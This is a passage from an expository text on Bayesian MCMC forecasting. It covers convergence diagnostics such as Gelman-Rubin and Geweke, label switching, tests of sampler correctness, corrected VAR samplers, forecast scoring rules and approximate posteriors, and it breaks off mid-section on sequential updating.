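| 4 | −1.60 | 13.3 |
| 5 | −3.06 | 13.8 |

The average variance $W$ is 18.9. The variance of the five averages is 3.03, so $\hat V=0.998\times18.9+1.2\times3.03\approx22.5$ and $\hat R=\sqrt{22.5/18.9}\approx1.09$. The full method adds a small correction for the uncertainty in $\hat V$, which raises $\hat R$ to about 1.12.

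A value of 1.12 meets the limit of 1.2 that Stata's *bayesstats grubin* manual page attributes to the literature, but not the stricter limit of 1.1 that it describes as common in practice. Both limits are lenient. For chains that no longer depend on their starting points, $\hat R^2$ is roughly 1 plus the inefficiency factor divided by $n$. Chains therefore meet the 1.1 limit once each holds as much information as about five independent draws, and the 1.2 limit once each holds as much as two or three. That may be enough to show that the chains agree, but it is far too little to estimate an endpoint of a 95% forecast interval accurately.

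The Gelman–Rubin diagnostic works best when chains settle in different places. If two chains for the VAR whose prior and data conflict stay near different peaks, four within-chain standard deviations apart, $\hat R$ is about 3.6, while Geweke's $z$ for either chain could look normal.

### One long run or several

Geyer's paper and Gelman and Rubin's appeared in the same issue of *Statistical Science* and gave opposite advice.

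Gelman and Rubin argued that a single chain can look stable long before it has explored the posterior. *Gibbs Sampler Gives False Sense of Security*, their companion paper, shows this with the Ising model, a grid of variables that each equal +1 or −1 and tend to match their neighbours. One chain seems to have converged, but a second chain, started elsewhere, disagrees with it and shows that it has not. In their comment on Geweke's paper, they added that a chain can falsely appear to have converged even if the quantity of interest has a posterior with one peak. A forecaster who runs only one chain cannot estimate the variance between chains.

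Geyer argued that no valid inference comes from runs that are too short, and that if a run is long enough, one suffices. Ten chains of 1,000 sweeps end much nearer their starting points than one chain of 10,000. He accepted that disagreement between chains proves they are too short, but he thought agreement did not show they were long enough. His example was the "witch's hat", a density with a broad flat brim and a narrow peak. A Gibbs sampler can only step from the brim to the peak if all but one of the coordinates already lie within the peak's range. If that range is a tenth of each axis and there are ten dimensions, the chance of this is about one in a billion, so many short chains with scattered starts would all miss the peak and agree with one another.

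He also objected that Gelman and Rubin's method relies on an accurate starting distribution rather than on the convergence of the chain. He argued that importance sampling would make better use of such a distribution when one is available. Cowles and Carlin record the related criticism that a forecaster must know the posterior to check that the starting points are more spread out than it is.

Geyer's own mistake complicates his argument. He had reanalysed one of Gelman and Rubin's examples and found no sign of trouble in a million sweeps. In a note added in proof, he reported that he had used the wrong prior, which made the posterior improper. The sampler had no distribution to converge to, yet the run stayed in a region that looked very much like the posterior under the correct prior. Starting a variance at $10^{-6}$ exposed the problem, because the chain then moved toward zero. But this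 starting value was far below any in samples from the correct posterior, so an ordinary set of dispersed starts might also have missed it.

The two positions can be combined. Geweke (1992) replied to Gelman and Rubin that a forecaster could run his method on several replicates and check that the variance estimated for each replicate's average matches the variance of those averages across replicates. This uses long runs and still tests for disagreement between them. On the single-processor machines of the time, it also multiplied the computing time, which is probably why many applied forecasters ran only one chain. That carried little risk for a plain autoregression, but a second chain from a different starting point was worth the extra time for a regime-switching model or a VAR with a tight prior.

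### What the diagnostics missed

Cowles and Carlin reviewed 13 convergence diagnostics and tried most of them on two small target distributions with known properties. They concluded that every method could miss the kind of convergence failure it was designed to detect.

In the three-dimensional normal example, four of the five chains passed Geweke's check on the last 500 sweeps. One of them was chain 5, whose average of −3.06 is more than seven of its own estimated standard errors from the true mean. This chain had stayed on one side of the distribution throughout. Its estimated standard error was too small because 500 sweeps were too few to show how long its excursions could last.

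The other target was a mixture of two normal distributions, which has two peaks. With one set of starting values, $\hat R$ was 6.09, a clear sign that the chains had not converged. With the same sampler and another set of starting values, it was 1.08, and Geweke's $z$ for two of those chains was −0.42 and 1.37. $\hat R$ can be low just because the starting values lie near the same peak, and a forecaster who doesn't know the number of peaks can't rule this out.

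Cowles and Carlin recommended running a few parallel chains, checking the autocorrelations and the correlations between parameters, and changing the parameterisation or the algorithm when these are high. For a single-move volatility sampler, changing the algorithm usually helps more than a longer run.

Vehtari and colleagues (2021) fixed several weaknesses in $\hat R$. The original version compares averages and variances, which mean little if the posterior has very heavy tails. They replace each draw with its rank among the draws from all the chains, and convert the ranks to normal scores before calculating $\hat R$. They split each chain in half, so that a steady drift shows up as a difference between halves. They also repeat the calculation on each draw's distance from the median, which detects chains that have the same centre but different spreads. Their recommended limit is 1.01, which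 by the rough formula above corresponds to about 50 independent draws per chain. The revised $\hat R$ still cannot detect a region that all the chains miss.

### When regimes swap names

If the parameters of both regimes in a two-regime switching model have the same prior, the posterior has a second peak by construction. Parameters that give regime 1 average growth of +1 and regime 2 average growth of −1 fit the data exactly as well as the same parameters with the regime labels exchanged, so the posterior consists of two mirror-image copies. There are six copies with three regimes and 24 with four.

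A Gibbs sampler often stays in one of the posterior's two copies, which differ only in the regimes' names. If the regimes are well separated, the chain would have to reassign nearly every date to swap the names, and it can't do that in small steps. Plots of its draws look stable, the autocorrelations are low and Geweke's $z$ is unremarkable, yet the chain has missed half the posterior. If it does cross occasionally, the draws for each regime's mean jump between +1 and −1, which statisticians call label switching.

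Label switching makes no difference to most forecasts. The density of the next observation is a sum over regimes, so renaming the regimes only changes the order of the terms. In a two-regime model, a chain that stays in one labeling gives the same predictive distribution as a chain that visits both equally, as long as the program simulates each future path from a single draw of the parameters and the current regime.

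Posterior averages of quantities that refer to a regime by its number, however, can be misleading. Suppose, in the example with averages of +1 and −1 and continuation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, that the chain spends half its time in each copy. The posterior mean of average growth is then 0 for both regimes, and both continuation probabilities average 0.8. A plug-in forecast using these averages is a single normal curve with variance 1, whereas the correct mixture has variance 1.99. The probability of regime 1 next quarter averages exactly one half whatever the data are.

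Label switching also affects forecasters who average several models, because the weights depend on each model's marginal likelihood, the constant $p(y_{1:T})$. One common method estimates this constant from the posterior density at one point. If the chain for a two-regime model has visited only one of the posterior's two copies, the density estimate is twice the true value and the marginal likelihood estimate is half the true value. A two-regime model that deserves equal weight with a plain autoregression then gets a weight of one third. With four regimes, the error is a factor of 24 and the weight falls to 4%.

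Gelman and Rubin's method can give false alarms when chains settle in copies of the posterior that differ only in their labels. If each average has a posterior standard deviation of 0.2, two such chains can produce an $\hat R$ of nearly 9 even if both give the same forecast. Applying the check to a quantity that doesn't depend on the labels, such as the forecast mean, avoids this problem.

In 2001 Frühwirth-Schnatter proposed forcing the switches with a permutation sampler, which renames the regimes at random at the end of each sweep so that the chain visits all the copies equally often. The forecaster then plots the draws and looks for a rule that separates the copies, such as "regime 1 has the higher average growth". Many researchers had imposed such a rule in advance, but if the regimes differ mainly in their variances, a rule about their averages fails to separate the copies and mixes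 the regimes up.

Randomly renaming the regimes only moves the chain between copies of the same explanation. The posterior may also have peaks that represent different explanations, for example one in which the regimes are booms and slumps and another in which they are calm and volatile periods. These peaks give different forecasts, and a chain can likewise miss one without any sign. Factor models have the same naming problem, and Chan (2023), in *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility*, notes that researchers can sort the draws into consistent groups after the run.

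### Testing the sampler itself

All these checks test whether the chain has converged, but they can't show whether it has converged to the right distribution. A chain will often mix well even if a formula has a wrong sign or a conditional distribution leaves something out.

Geweke (2004), in *Getting it right*, introduced a test for such errors. A Bayesian model specifies a joint distribution for the parameters and the data, and there are two ways to simulate it:

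- Draw the parameters from the prior, then draw data from the model given those parameters. Each repetition is independent and doesn't involve the MCMC program at all.
- Start from one such pair and alternate between two moves. Apply a sweep of the MCMC program to the parameters given the current data, then draw new data given the new parameters.

If the MCMC program leaves the posterior unchanged for every data set, the alternating scheme leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The parameters from both simulators must then follow the prior. The researcher compares averages of chosen functions from the two with a $z$ statistic, much as when comparing early and late draws. Geweke used the test to find and correct errors in two published articles.

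The test is powerful because small errors accumulate. For example, if ten observations come from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and the mean has a standard normal prior, the posterior mean is 10/11 of the sample average. A bug that adds 0.01 to every draw of the mean shifts it by a thirtieth of the posterior standard deviation, too little to notice in an application. In the alternating scheme, however, each new data set is centred on the shifted draw and the next draw is shifted again, so the average settles at $0.01\times11=0.11$ instead of 0. With 100,000 sweeps, that is more than seven standard errors from 0.

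The same mechanism makes the test slow. In this example the alternating chain has an inefficiency factor of 21, and with 200 observations it would be 401. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) notes that the $z$ statistics are meaningless until this auxiliary chain has converged, and proposes a method that does not need one. The researcher draws a parameter from the prior, simulates data from it, runs the sampler on those data and records the rank of the true parameter among the draws. If the sampler is correct, the ranks should be uniform over many repetitions. The method requires a complete MCMC run for every simulated data set, and dependence between draws distorts the ranks unless the researcher thins the draws.

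Neither method locates the error. *Testing MCMC code* (2014) shows Geweke's test detecting an error in a program where someone had typed 0.51 for 0.5. The paper recommends testing each conditional distribution separately first, because a failed joint test leaves the programmer to search the code for the mistake.

Researchers still find errors in published samplers. *An MCMC hypothesis test to check a claimed sampler* (2025) rejects a 2013 algorithm for the G-Wishart distribution, which statisticians use for inverse covariance matrices with some elements fixed at zero. The algorithm's errors seem fairly small, but it is hard to know how much they matter when the algorithm is one step in a larger chain.

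### A step in the wrong order

Two corrections directly affect forecasting with VARs. One concerns Giorgio Primiceri's 2005 model, in which the coefficients of a VAR, the variances of its shocks and the relations between those shocks all drift over time. Economists have used the model widely to study monetary policy and to forecast.

Primiceri drew the volatilities by applying the seven-component mixture of Kim and colleagues to the residuals of each equation, which the program can calculate once it has values for the coefficients. Each sweep of the published sampler had three steps:

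1. Draw the path of volatilities, given the coefficients and the mixture indicators.
2. Draw the indicators, given the volatilities and the coefficients.
3. Draw the coefficients and the remaining parameters, given the volatilities.

Del Negro and Primiceri (2013) explained the mistake in *Time-Varying Structural Vector Autoregressions and Monetary Policy*, a correction published in a journal in 2015. A Gibbs step has to condition on all the other blocks, and step 3 ignores the indicators. Primiceri had assumed that omitting them made no difference, but an indicator contains information about the size of a residual, which depends on the coefficients.

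For example, suppose the true log variance at some date is 0, and the residual there is tiny under the current coefficients, with a log square of −5. Step 2 will probably choose the component with mean −5.24. Step 3 then draws new coefficients without taking this choice into account, and the residual may now be of ordinary size, with a log square of 0. In the next sweep, step 1 still subtracts −5.24, so the date suggests a log variance of 5.24, or a standard deviation about 14 times too large. The neighbouring dates correct most of this error, but some false movement remains. When a large residual becomes ordinary, the error goes the other way and the suggested variance is too small.

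Exchanging steps 2 and 3 fixes the error. The program now draws the coefficients given the volatilities, then the indicators given the new coefficients, and finally the volatilities. The coefficients and indicators form a single block, drawn jointly in two stages, so the first stage can validly leave out the indicators. The steps themselves stay the same. The univariate sampler of Kim and colleagues didn't have this problem, although it draws its parameters after the indicators, because $\phi$, $\sigma$ and $\mu$ don't affect the residuals and are therefore independent of the indicators given the path of volatilities.

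Del Negro and Primiceri ran Geweke's joint test with only ten dates, because with a sample of realistic length the alternating chain would have taken too long to converge. They compared the distribution of the log volatilities under the two simulators. The two distributions differed greatly for the original sampler and were close for the reordered one. The small remaining difference came from the mixture approximation, since it vanished when they added a Metropolis–Hastings step to correct for the approximation. Adding the same step to the original sampler did not help.

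They then re-estimated the 2005 model with 70,000 draws, discarding the first 20,000. The results were qualitatively similar, but some of the drifting quantities were smoother. The volatility of monetary policy shocks, for instance, varied less than in the original, consistent with the example above. They compared volatilities and responses to shocks but not forecasts, so the comparison does not show how much the error had affected predictive distributions. Exaggerated swings in volatility would make some forecast intervals too wide and others too narrow.

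The mistake had spread by then, and Del Negro and Primiceri warned users of other VARs, factor models and structural macroeconomic models with the same volatility step to check the order of their sampling steps. In one case the published appendix described the wrong order, but the program used the right one. A public program for this model dates from 2010 and adopted the new order in May 2013, according to the software forum thread *VAR with time-varying parameters and stochastic volatility*. Its author revised it again in January 2014 because it had not set a starting value for the log volatilities before the main loop.

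### Missing information in large VARs

The other correction concerns speed. In a VAR with $N$ series, changing volatility and a flexible prior, the computation needed to draw all the coefficients together grows as $N^6$. In 2019 Andrea Carriero, Todd Clark and Massimiliano Marcellino published an algorithm that draws them one equation at a time, in order, which reduces the growth to $N^4$ and allowed forecasters to handle dozens of series.

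Bognanni (2022), in *Comment on "Large Bayesian vector autoregressions with stochastic volatility and non-conjugate priors"*, proved that the fast algorithm and the slow one generally sample from different distributions. With two series and one predictor $x_t$, the model is

$$y_{1t}=\pi_1x_t+e_{1t},\qquad y_{2t}=\pi_2x_t+a\,e_{1t}+e_{2t}.$$

The algorithm drew $\pi_1$ from the first series alone, then drew $\pi_2$ given $\pi_1$ and both series. The second draw is correct, but the first should also have used $y_2$. The shock $e_1$ appears in both equations, so the second series contains information about $e_1$ and hence about $\pi_1$.

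How much precision is lost depends on the prior and on the correlation between the shocks of the two equations. If the prior on $\pi_2$ is flat, $\pi_2$ can adjust to offset any change in $\pi_1$, and no precision is lost. A tight prior limits this adjustment. Suppose $x_t$ is last period's value of the first series, $\sum x_t^2=100$, the shocks have variance 1, and the prior standard deviations are Litterman's, 0.2 for $\pi_1$ and 0.04 for $\pi_2$. If the correlation is 0.3, the correct posterior standard deviation of $\pi_1$ is 0.087 and the algorithm gives 0.089. If the correlation is 0.9, the correct value is 0.053 and the algorithm still gives 0.089.

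Carriero, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Corrigendum to "Large Bayesian vector autoregressions with stochastic volatility and non-conjugate priors"*, accepted the criticism and replaced the step. The new algorithm draws each equation's coefficients given all the other coefficients, using the data from that equation and every later one. Computation still grows with $N^4$, but with 20 series each draw takes about 3.25 times as long. The draws are also more strongly autocorrelated, because the coefficients are no longer drawn in one block. Comparing convergence diagnostics would therefore have led a forecaster to choose the earlier, incorrect version.

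Their timings, for monthly US data with 13 lags, show why people wanted a shortcut:

| Series | Ten joint draws, original slow method | Ten draws, corrected fast method |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 40 | about 20 minutes | 27 seconds |

A run of 22,000 sweeps with 20 series takes about 20 hours with the slow method and an hour and a half with the corrected one. The two methods gave matching posterior densities.

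Carriero and colleagues re-estimated the 20-variable model, repeated the forecasting exercise and reached the same conclusions as in 2019. In a plot of responses to an interest rate shock, the original algorithm's results occasionally differed from those of the other two. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino's *Corrigendum* (2022) also corrected a 2018 article on economic uncertainty that had used the faulty step. The changes were small and the main findings held. Carriero and colleagues caution that the difference could be larger in other applications. The two-series example suggests checking models with tight priors and strongly correlated shocks.

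## Accuracy on data held back from fitting

A correct sampler that has converged still produces poor forecasts if the model or the prior is poor. To measure accuracy, forecasters hold back part of a series, fit the model to the rest and compare the forecasts with what happened. Most use an expanding window, fitting the model to the data up to date $T$, forecasting $T+1$, then adding the new observation and refitting until the series ends.

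Martin and colleagues quote Clive Granger's 1986 claim that "a good Bayesian will beat a non-Bayesian", who will beat a bad Bayesian. Even when an MCMC forecast does beat a non-Bayesian one on held-back data, the reason is often unclear, because the two tend to differ in several ways at once. The MCMC forecast may use a richer model, an informative prior, or an average over parameter values instead of a single estimate.

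### How forecasters score a forecast

The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared gap between the outcome and the point forecast, usually the mean of the predictive distribution. It does not depend on the rest of the distribution.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals, which should be about 95% for 95% intervals. It is noisy in short tests. With 40 independent forecasts its standard error is 3.4 percentage points, so 36 hits out of 40 doesn't prove that the intervals are too narrow. Coverage also doesn't reward narrow intervals. The interval score, for which lower is better, adds the width of the interval to a penalty for each miss. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside.

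The log predictive score is the logarithm of the forecast density at the observed outcome, so a higher score is better. The table gives the scores of two normal forecasts with mean 2.

| Outcome | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 1.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.92 | −1.13 |
| 3 | −1.42 | −1.46 |
| 5 | −5.42 | −4.06 |

The wider forecast scores slightly worse on ordinary outcomes but much better on a rare one. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster has no incentive to report anything but their best judgment (Frazier, Maneesoonthorn and colleagues, 2017, *Approximate Bayesian Forecasting*). The log score and the CRPS are both proper.

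The log score has a direct link to Bayes' theorem. The marginal likelihood of a series equals the product of its one-step predictive densities,

$$p(y_{1:T})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1}),$$

so its logarithm is the sum of the log scores from the first observation onwards. If one model's total is 3 higher than another's, the odds shift in its favour by a factor of about 20. The early terms depend heavily on the prior, which is one reason to start scoring only after an initial stretch of data.

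### How much averaging over parameters can add

In an autoregression or a VAR, averaging over the parameters gives the same one-step forecast mean, and so the same RMSE, as plugging in their posterior means. Any one-step gain in RMSE must therefore come from the model or the prior. Averaging improves the width of the forecast distribution.

The next table shows the size of that benefit for one-step normal forecasts. The first column is the extra forecast variance from parameter uncertainty, as a percentage of the shock variance. The 3.6% and 36% come from the AR(1) example with a long and a short series respectively, and 13% is the average for an equation with 13 coefficients and 100 observations. The last column is the number of independent forecasts needed for the expected gain in log score to reach twice its standard error.

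| Extra variance | Gain in log score per forecast | Coverage of the plug-in 95% interval | Outcomes below the plug-in 1% point | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 0.0003 | 94.6% | 1.1% | 26,000 |
| 13% | 0.004 | 93.5% | 1.4% | 2,200 |
| 36% | 0.026 | 90.7% | 2.3% | 380 |

Collecting 380 quarterly forecasts takes 95 years, so a test on one country's output growth has almost no chance of detecting a real gain from averaging. Averaging has its largest effect in the tails. In the last row, a bank that sets aside enough money to cover its plug-in 1% loss would have larger losses more than twice as often as it expects.

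The evidence is even weaker at long horizons, because forecasts for overlapping periods share the same shocks. Forty quarters contain only five separate two-year periods. The quarters also come from a single stretch of history, so a model that forecasts well in a calm decade may fail in the next one.

MCMC can improve accuracy on held-back data only indirectly, by letting a forecaster use a model or prior that would otherwise be too hard to compute. Two correct samplers for the same model and prior converge to the same predictive distribution, so their scores differ only through simulation error.

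### Gains from informative priors

Forecasters were using informative priors successfully before they had MCMC. Zellner and Hong (1988), in *Forecasting International Growth Rates Using Bayesian Shrinkage and Other Procedures*, forecast annual output growth in 18 countries for each year from 1974 to 1984. Shrinkage pulls each country's estimates towards those for the whole group, which makes estimates from short national records more stable. They compared several shrinkage methods with other procedures and with OECD forecasts, and found that the autoregressions with leading indicators from their earlier nine-country work still did well on the larger data set. Min and Zellner (1993), in *Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods for combining models and forecasts*, also forecast growth rates, this time by combining several models. By 2001, forecasters could also derive the shrinkage forecast from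 a hierarchical model and fit that model with a Gibbs sampler.

For VARs, Kadiyala and Karlsson's *Numerical Methods for Estimation and Inference in Bayesian VAR-Models* (1997) came closest to separating the effect of the prior from that of the computation. It compared Gibbs sampling with importance sampling, and it compared forecasts under the Minnesota prior with forecasts under several alternatives. The alternatives forecast better in many cases. Both computational methods target the same posterior, so the better forecasts came from the priors. The comparison didn't require MCMC, since Karlsson's thesis, *Bayesian analysis of vector autoregressions*, had already used importance sampling to judge such priors by their forecasts.

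In his later survey, Karlsson attributes the gain to the large number of coefficients. A VAR with 22 variables and four lags has 89 coefficients in each equation. With 150 quarters of data and no prior information, estimation error adds about 59% to the one-step forecast variance, and so about 26% to the RMSE. A prior that pulls most of these coefficients towards zero removes much of this error but introduces some bias.

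Karlsson reports a 2012 experiment by Domenico Giannone and co-authors that fits this account. They forecast US output, the price level and the federal funds rate using VARs with 3, 7 and 22 variables. The mean squared errors of the Bayesian VARs fell as the models grew, while those of VARs fitted by least squares did not. The largest Bayesian VAR forecast prices one and four quarters ahead, and the funds rate one quarter ahead, more accurately than a factor model built from 149 series. MCMC had a small role because the prior was conjugate once its tightness was fixed, so only the few settings that control the tightness needed a Metropolis–Hastings step.

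MCMC mattered more for a prior that Mattias Villani published in 2009. Forecasters often have a firm opinion about the long-run average of a series, such as inflation in a country with an official target, but a VAR in its usual form has no parameter for it. In an AR(1) with coefficient 0.9, raising the intercept from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the long-run average from 2 to 3. Villani rewrote the VAR in terms of deviations from the average and put the prior on the average itself. The averages and the lag coefficients then multiply each other, as in Chib's regression with autoregressive errors, and a Gibbs sampler handles them the same way.

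The long-run average strongly affects forecasts at long horizons. With a coefficient of 0.9, an eight-quarter forecast moves 57% of the way from the latest value to that average, so a one-point error in the average shifts the forecast by 0.57 points.

Karlsson summarises several tests of this steady-state prior:

- **Sweden, 1999–2005.** Villani used seven variables, and the prior performed considerably better for the Swedish series than a standard Bayesian VAR or a VAR fitted by maximum likelihood.
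- **Swedish inflation and interest rates.** Pär Österholm found large gains for the interest rate but very little difference for inflation.
- **Inflation in six countries.** Meredith Beechey and Österholm used single-series models centred on the inflation targets. The gains were large for Australia, New Zealand and Sweden, smaller for Canada, and absent for the UK. For the US, which had no official target, they were substantial if the unofficial target had stayed constant and absent if it had shifted in 1993.

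The US result shows how much these gains depend on the long-run average the forecaster chooses. A researcher who chooses that average years after the test period may also use hindsight unintentionally. Jonathan Wright avoided this problem in 2010 by setting the prior averages, at each forecast date, to the latest long-run expectations from a survey of professional forecasters. In a monthly US model with ten variables, this prior beat the Minnesota prior, and both beat least squares. Wright's VAR forecasts were mostly no better than the surveys' own short-term forecasts, with a few significant exceptions.

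Sweden's central bank used a steady-state VAR alongside a structural economic model. According to Karlsson, a 2007 evaluation found that the VAR forecast inflation better than the structural model up to five quarters ahead, while the structural model had a lower RMSE at seven and eight quarters. Both beat the bank's official inflation forecasts. For output growth, the two models performed about equally, and the official forecasts beat both at most horizons.

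### Gains from changing volatility

Models with changing volatility, whose likelihoods are hard to compute, are the clearest case of MCMC helping forecasters indirectly. Suppose the shocks to output had a standard deviation of 2 points in the first half of a sample and 1 point in the second half, roughly as happened when the US economy became calmer in the mid-1980s. A model with constant variance estimates a standard deviation of about 1.58 points. In the calm period, its 70% intervals contain 90% of outcomes, and its log score is 0.16 worse per forecast than that of a model with the correct current variance. Both models have the same RMSE.

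That loss is about 40 times the gain from averaging over 13 coefficients with 100 observations. It reaches twice its standard error after about 29 forecasts, or seven years of quarterly data. This helps explain why tests on real data have found gains from allowing volatility to change more easily than gains from averaging over parameters.

Bos, Mahieu and van Dijk (2000) ran an early test of the financial gains in *Daily exchange rate behaviour and hedging of currency risk*. They used MCMC to fit models of daily exchange rates, including GARCH, stochastic volatility and heavy-tailed versions. They then used each model's forecasts to decide how much currency risk to hedge, and calculated the resulting payoffs and utilities. They concluded that modelling the changing features of returns may improve hedging. The working-paper version (Bos, Mahieu and van Dijk, 1999) had concluded more firmly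 that such modelling pays off compared with a model of efficient markets. They also found that the hedging decision depended strongly on how a model represented persistence and volatility.

Geweke and Gianni Amisano published a longer test on daily returns in 2010, comparing five models' forecasts of the S&P 500 index from 1976 to 2005. They ranked the models by predictive likelihood, another form of the log score. They also calculated, for each day, the probability that the forecast had given to a return at or below the one that occurred. If a model's forecasts are correct, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a bulge near 0 means that large losses occurred more often than the model forecast. Each method exposed strengths and weaknesses that the other missed. The ranking, for example, could identify the best of the five models but couldn't show whether that model fit the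 data.

In 2011, Todd Clark tested VARs with stochastic volatility by forecasting US output growth, unemployment, inflation and the federal funds rate, using the data as they stood at each forecast date, before later revisions. Adding stochastic volatility materially improved the density forecasts. Chan cites Clark's article among several that support changing volatility in small VARs, and lists two more studies, from 2013 and 2019, in which VARs with stochastic volatility forecast better than those with constant variance.

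The evidence is more mixed for models whose coefficients also drift. Antonello D'Agostino, Luca Gambetti and Giannone used such a VAR in 2013 to forecast US inflation, unemployment and the interest rate. Its inflation forecasts were much more accurate than those of fixed-coefficient VARs, single-series models and a random walk, including after the mid-1980s, when inflation was unusually hard to forecast. In Wright's comparison, however, a drifting VAR was only slightly more accurate than his fixed-coefficient VARs, and a simpler model with a drifting average and stochastic volatility did worse. Timothy Cogley, Sergei Morozov and Thomas Sargent applied a drifting VAR to UK inflation in 2005 and compared its predictive distributions with the Bank of England's fan charts. This comparison shows where the two forecasts differ, but judging which is more accurate requires many outcomes.

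Density forecasts from these models can also depend on the order in which the variables enter the VAR, which is an arbitrary choice. In Primiceri's model, this order changes the implied prior on the shock variances. Chan describes a 2022 test by Jonas Arias and co-authors, who forecast four US variables under all 24 orderings. The density forecasts sometimes differed substantially, but the point forecasts were essentially the same, so the RMSE alone would not reveal the problem.

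Wright's comparison predates the 2013 correction to the order of steps in Primiceri's sampler, so its drifting VAR may have used the faulty version. If so, the model forecast competitively despite the fault. The forecasting conclusions of Carriero and colleagues also still held after their sampler was corrected. Good forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a sampler is correct.

### Do forecasts need the exact posterior?

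If forecasts can stay accurate despite a sampler error, they may also stay accurate despite a deliberate approximation. Researchers call MCMC exact because its simulation error shrinks towards zero as the chain gets longer, whereas more computing does not remove the error of an approximate method.

Frazier and colleagues tested approximate Bayesian computation, which needs no likelihood and no Markov chain:

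1. Draw parameter values from the prior.
2. Simulate a series from the model with those values.
3. Calculate a few summary statistics, such as the autocovariances, for the simulated series and the real one.
4. Repeat many times, and keep the small share of draws whose statistics are closest to the real ones.

The draws are independent, so a computer can produce them in parallel. But the summaries lose information, which can make the posterior far too wide.

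The main comparison with MCMC used data from a moving-average model with two lags. The first forecast used 500 observations, and the test ran for 500 one-step forecasts. The approximate posteriors of all three parameters were very inaccurate, yet the forecast densities were close to the exact one. The average log score was −1.40 for MCMC and between −1.43 and −1.42 for the four approximate versions. MCMC took just over six minutes for one forecast, about 115 times as long as the approximation. In another example, with count data, the scores were equal to two decimal places.

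With a series this long, the next shock accounts for almost all the forecast variance, so even a much wider posterior adds little to it. A gap of 0.02 in log score is about the loss that a 4% increase in the variance of the forecast errors would cause. That is small for a single forecast, but over 500 forecasts it adds up to roughly 10, which corresponds to odds of about 20,000 to 1 in favour of the exact forecasts.

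Frazier and colleagues also proved that the approximate and exact forecasts become identical as the series gets longer, provided that both posteriors settle on the true parameter values. In their simulations, forecasts from the three sets of summary statistics that met this condition moved steadily closer to the exact ones, while forecasts from a fourth set that did not meet it did not converge in the same way. Over the same range, from 500 to 5,000 observations, the approximate method's speed advantage shrinks from a factor of 115 to about 5 because it needs many more simulated series.

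For a stochastic volatility model, however, the approximate forecast was almost the same as the exact one only if the program estimated today's volatility by running a particle filter over the actual returns. When the program instead simulated volatility forward from the approximate parameters, the forecast was inaccurate. The sterling example suggests why. An ordinary swing in volatility can double the standard deviation of the daily return, so ignoring current volatility reduces forecast accuracy far more than using a rough value of $\phi$.

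*Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, concluded from studies of this kind that computing the forecast from an approximate posterior does not significantly reduce accuracy. *Variational Bayes in State Space Models* (Frazier, Loaiza-Maya and Martin, 2021) showed that this conclusion has limits by comparing MCMC with variational methods, which search a simple family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. One variational method approximated only the parameters' posterior and simulated the hidden states, and another approximated the states as well.

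They simulated series of 11,000 observations from a model with a hidden level and a hidden volatility, and made 10,000 one-step forecasts of each series. The table shows the average log scores.

| What persists in the simulated series | MCMC | Variational, states simulated | Variational, states approximated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level only | −1.260 | −1.261 | −1.262 |
| Volatility only | −1.193 | −1.194 | −1.212 |
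| Level and volatility | −1.268 | −1.271 | −1.301 |

In the last row, the cruder method's errors in estimating volatility were about ten times those of MCMC, but its log score was only 0.033 lower. Its forecasts were worst in the tails, with an interval score 6% worse than that of MCMC, compared with about 1% worse for CRPS. According to Frazier and colleagues, this is probably because the approximate posterior's tails are too thin, so the forecast leaves out part of the parameter uncertainty.

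The differences were smaller in tests with 100 or 1,000 forecasts. Ten thousand forecasts correspond to 40 years of trading days, or 2,500 years of quarterly data, so a macroeconomic forecaster could hardly detect such a gap from real outcomes. A bank that forecasts its losses every day might detect it. In this small model, the cruder approximate method also took about twice as long as MCMC.

None of these simulations covers the case in which parameter uncertainty matters most, a short series with many coefficients. They used models with two to six parameters and at least 100 observations. In a VAR with 89 coefficients per equation and 150 quarters of data, parameter uncertainty contributes a large part of the forecast variance, so a method that understates it would produce intervals that are clearly too narrow. The theorem on long series does not rule this out.

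The cruder variational method was also designed for much larger problems than this test. *Gaussian variational approximation for high-dimensional state space models* (2018) introduces it and applies it to a model so large that MCMC mixed too poorly to produce a single effective draw. A forecaster with such a model has no exact forecast to compare with the approximate one, but can still use held-back data to check whether the approximate forecast beats one from a smaller model that MCMC can handle.

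## Updating forecasts as new data arrived

MCMC suits a forecaster who fits a model once. Someone who forecasts routinely gets a new observation every day or quarter, and each one changes the posterior of every parameter and hidden state. A Markov chain has no step for updating old draws to match the new posterior, so the forecaster has to discard them and run the chain again. Carlo Berzuini and co-authors complained in 1997 that this wasted information and slowed responses to new data, according to Bognanni and Zito (2019) in *Sequential Bayesian Inference for Vector Autoregressions with Stochastic Volatility*.

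### The cost of starting again

In a state-space model, the time per sweep is proportional to the length of the series, so the total time for refitting at every date grows with the square of that length. A plain autoregression avoids this growth because its sweeps use stored sums instead of the full series, but it still needs a new chain at each date.

Kim and colleagues ran 2,500 sweeps of the reweighted integration sampler through 946 daily sterling returns in 97 seconds on a 200 MHz machine. At that rate, refitting one model to one series every day for 500 days would take 13.5 hours. If the 500 days came after the first 946, the average refit would cover nearly 1,200 returns and the total would be about 17 hours. Comparing five models on ten currencies would take at least four weeks on the same machine.

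Live forecasting was less demanding. Refitting the model once after the market closed was easy for a single exchange rate, but a bank that followed 1,000 shares would have needed 27 hours of computing for every trading day. Forecasters could split the dates of a test between several computers, since the chains for different dates are independent. They could also start each chain from the previous day's last draw, which avoids most of the burn-in but doesn't reduce the number of sweeps they need to keep.

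### Reweighting old draws and refitting less often

A forecaster can also keep yesterday's draws and change their weights. If $\theta^{(i)}$ is a draw from the posterior at date $t$, its weight after the next observation is

$$w_i\propto p(y_{t+1}\mid y_{1:t},\theta^{(i)}),$$

the density that this draw gave to the value that occurred. This is importance sampling with yesterday's posterior as the proposal. The average of these densities also estimates the predictive density at the outcome, so the log score needs no extra work.

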